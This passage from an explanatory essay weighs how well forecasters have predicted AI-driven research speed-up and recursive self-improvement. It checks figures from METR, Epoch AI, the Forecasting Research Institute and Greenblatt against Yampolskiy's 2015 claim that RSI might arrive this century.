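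In November, the group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast for this speed-up, the quantity that matters most for RSI, had gone from far too high to too low in nine months. Some of the reversal may be measurement error, since nobody could measure the speed-up directly in February or November. But if forecasters cannot agree on how large the speed-up is now, they have little chance of predicting when it will reach a given level.

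Greenblatt has also erred in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible for 2025 had not happened. In 2026, thezvi reports, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, well below METR's estimate. He had also expected the time horizon on large software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long.

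Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups may have done about equally well because people can agree on next year's test scores while disagreeing about whether high scores lead to AI that can do research. If so, accuracy over one year is a poor guide to who is right about 2030 or 2050.

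In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the experts' median forecasts for two related questions also seem inconsistent. In April 2026, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The experts' median forecast was that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The two medians can also come from different experts, so no single expert's answers need be inconsistent.

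Some forecasts about acceleration remain unresolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI came to outperform people on month-long research projects. That rate of progress would be three times the usual pace, compared with METR's estimate of about twice the usual pace for one company. The 8% estimate now looks low, but the event hasn't happened.

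### How much "this century" claimed

Given this record, Yampolskiy was wise to choose a wide window. The 21st century had 85 years left after 2015, so an error of ten or twenty years in the forecasts available at the time would rarely have mattered.

His claim that RSI software *might* arrive needs little evidence, and it would be true even if none ever arrived. Suppose someone in 2015 knew only that RSI would arrive at some time in the next 500 years and considered every year equally likely. The chance of it arriving by 2100 would be 85/500, or 17%, which is more than enough to justify "might". That figure depends partly on the assumption that RSI will arrive at all, which nobody had established in 2015.

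The stronger claim, that RSI would probably arrive this century, was poorly supported in 2015, though later progress has made it more credible. Surveys at the time gave dates only for human-level machines, and even those dates were less secure than they seemed because they depended on how the question was worded. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead, the median forecast was after 2100 even in 2023.

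The newer forecasts are easier to prove wrong. Yampolskiy's forecast can't be proven wrong before 2101, but the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have failed if no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development.
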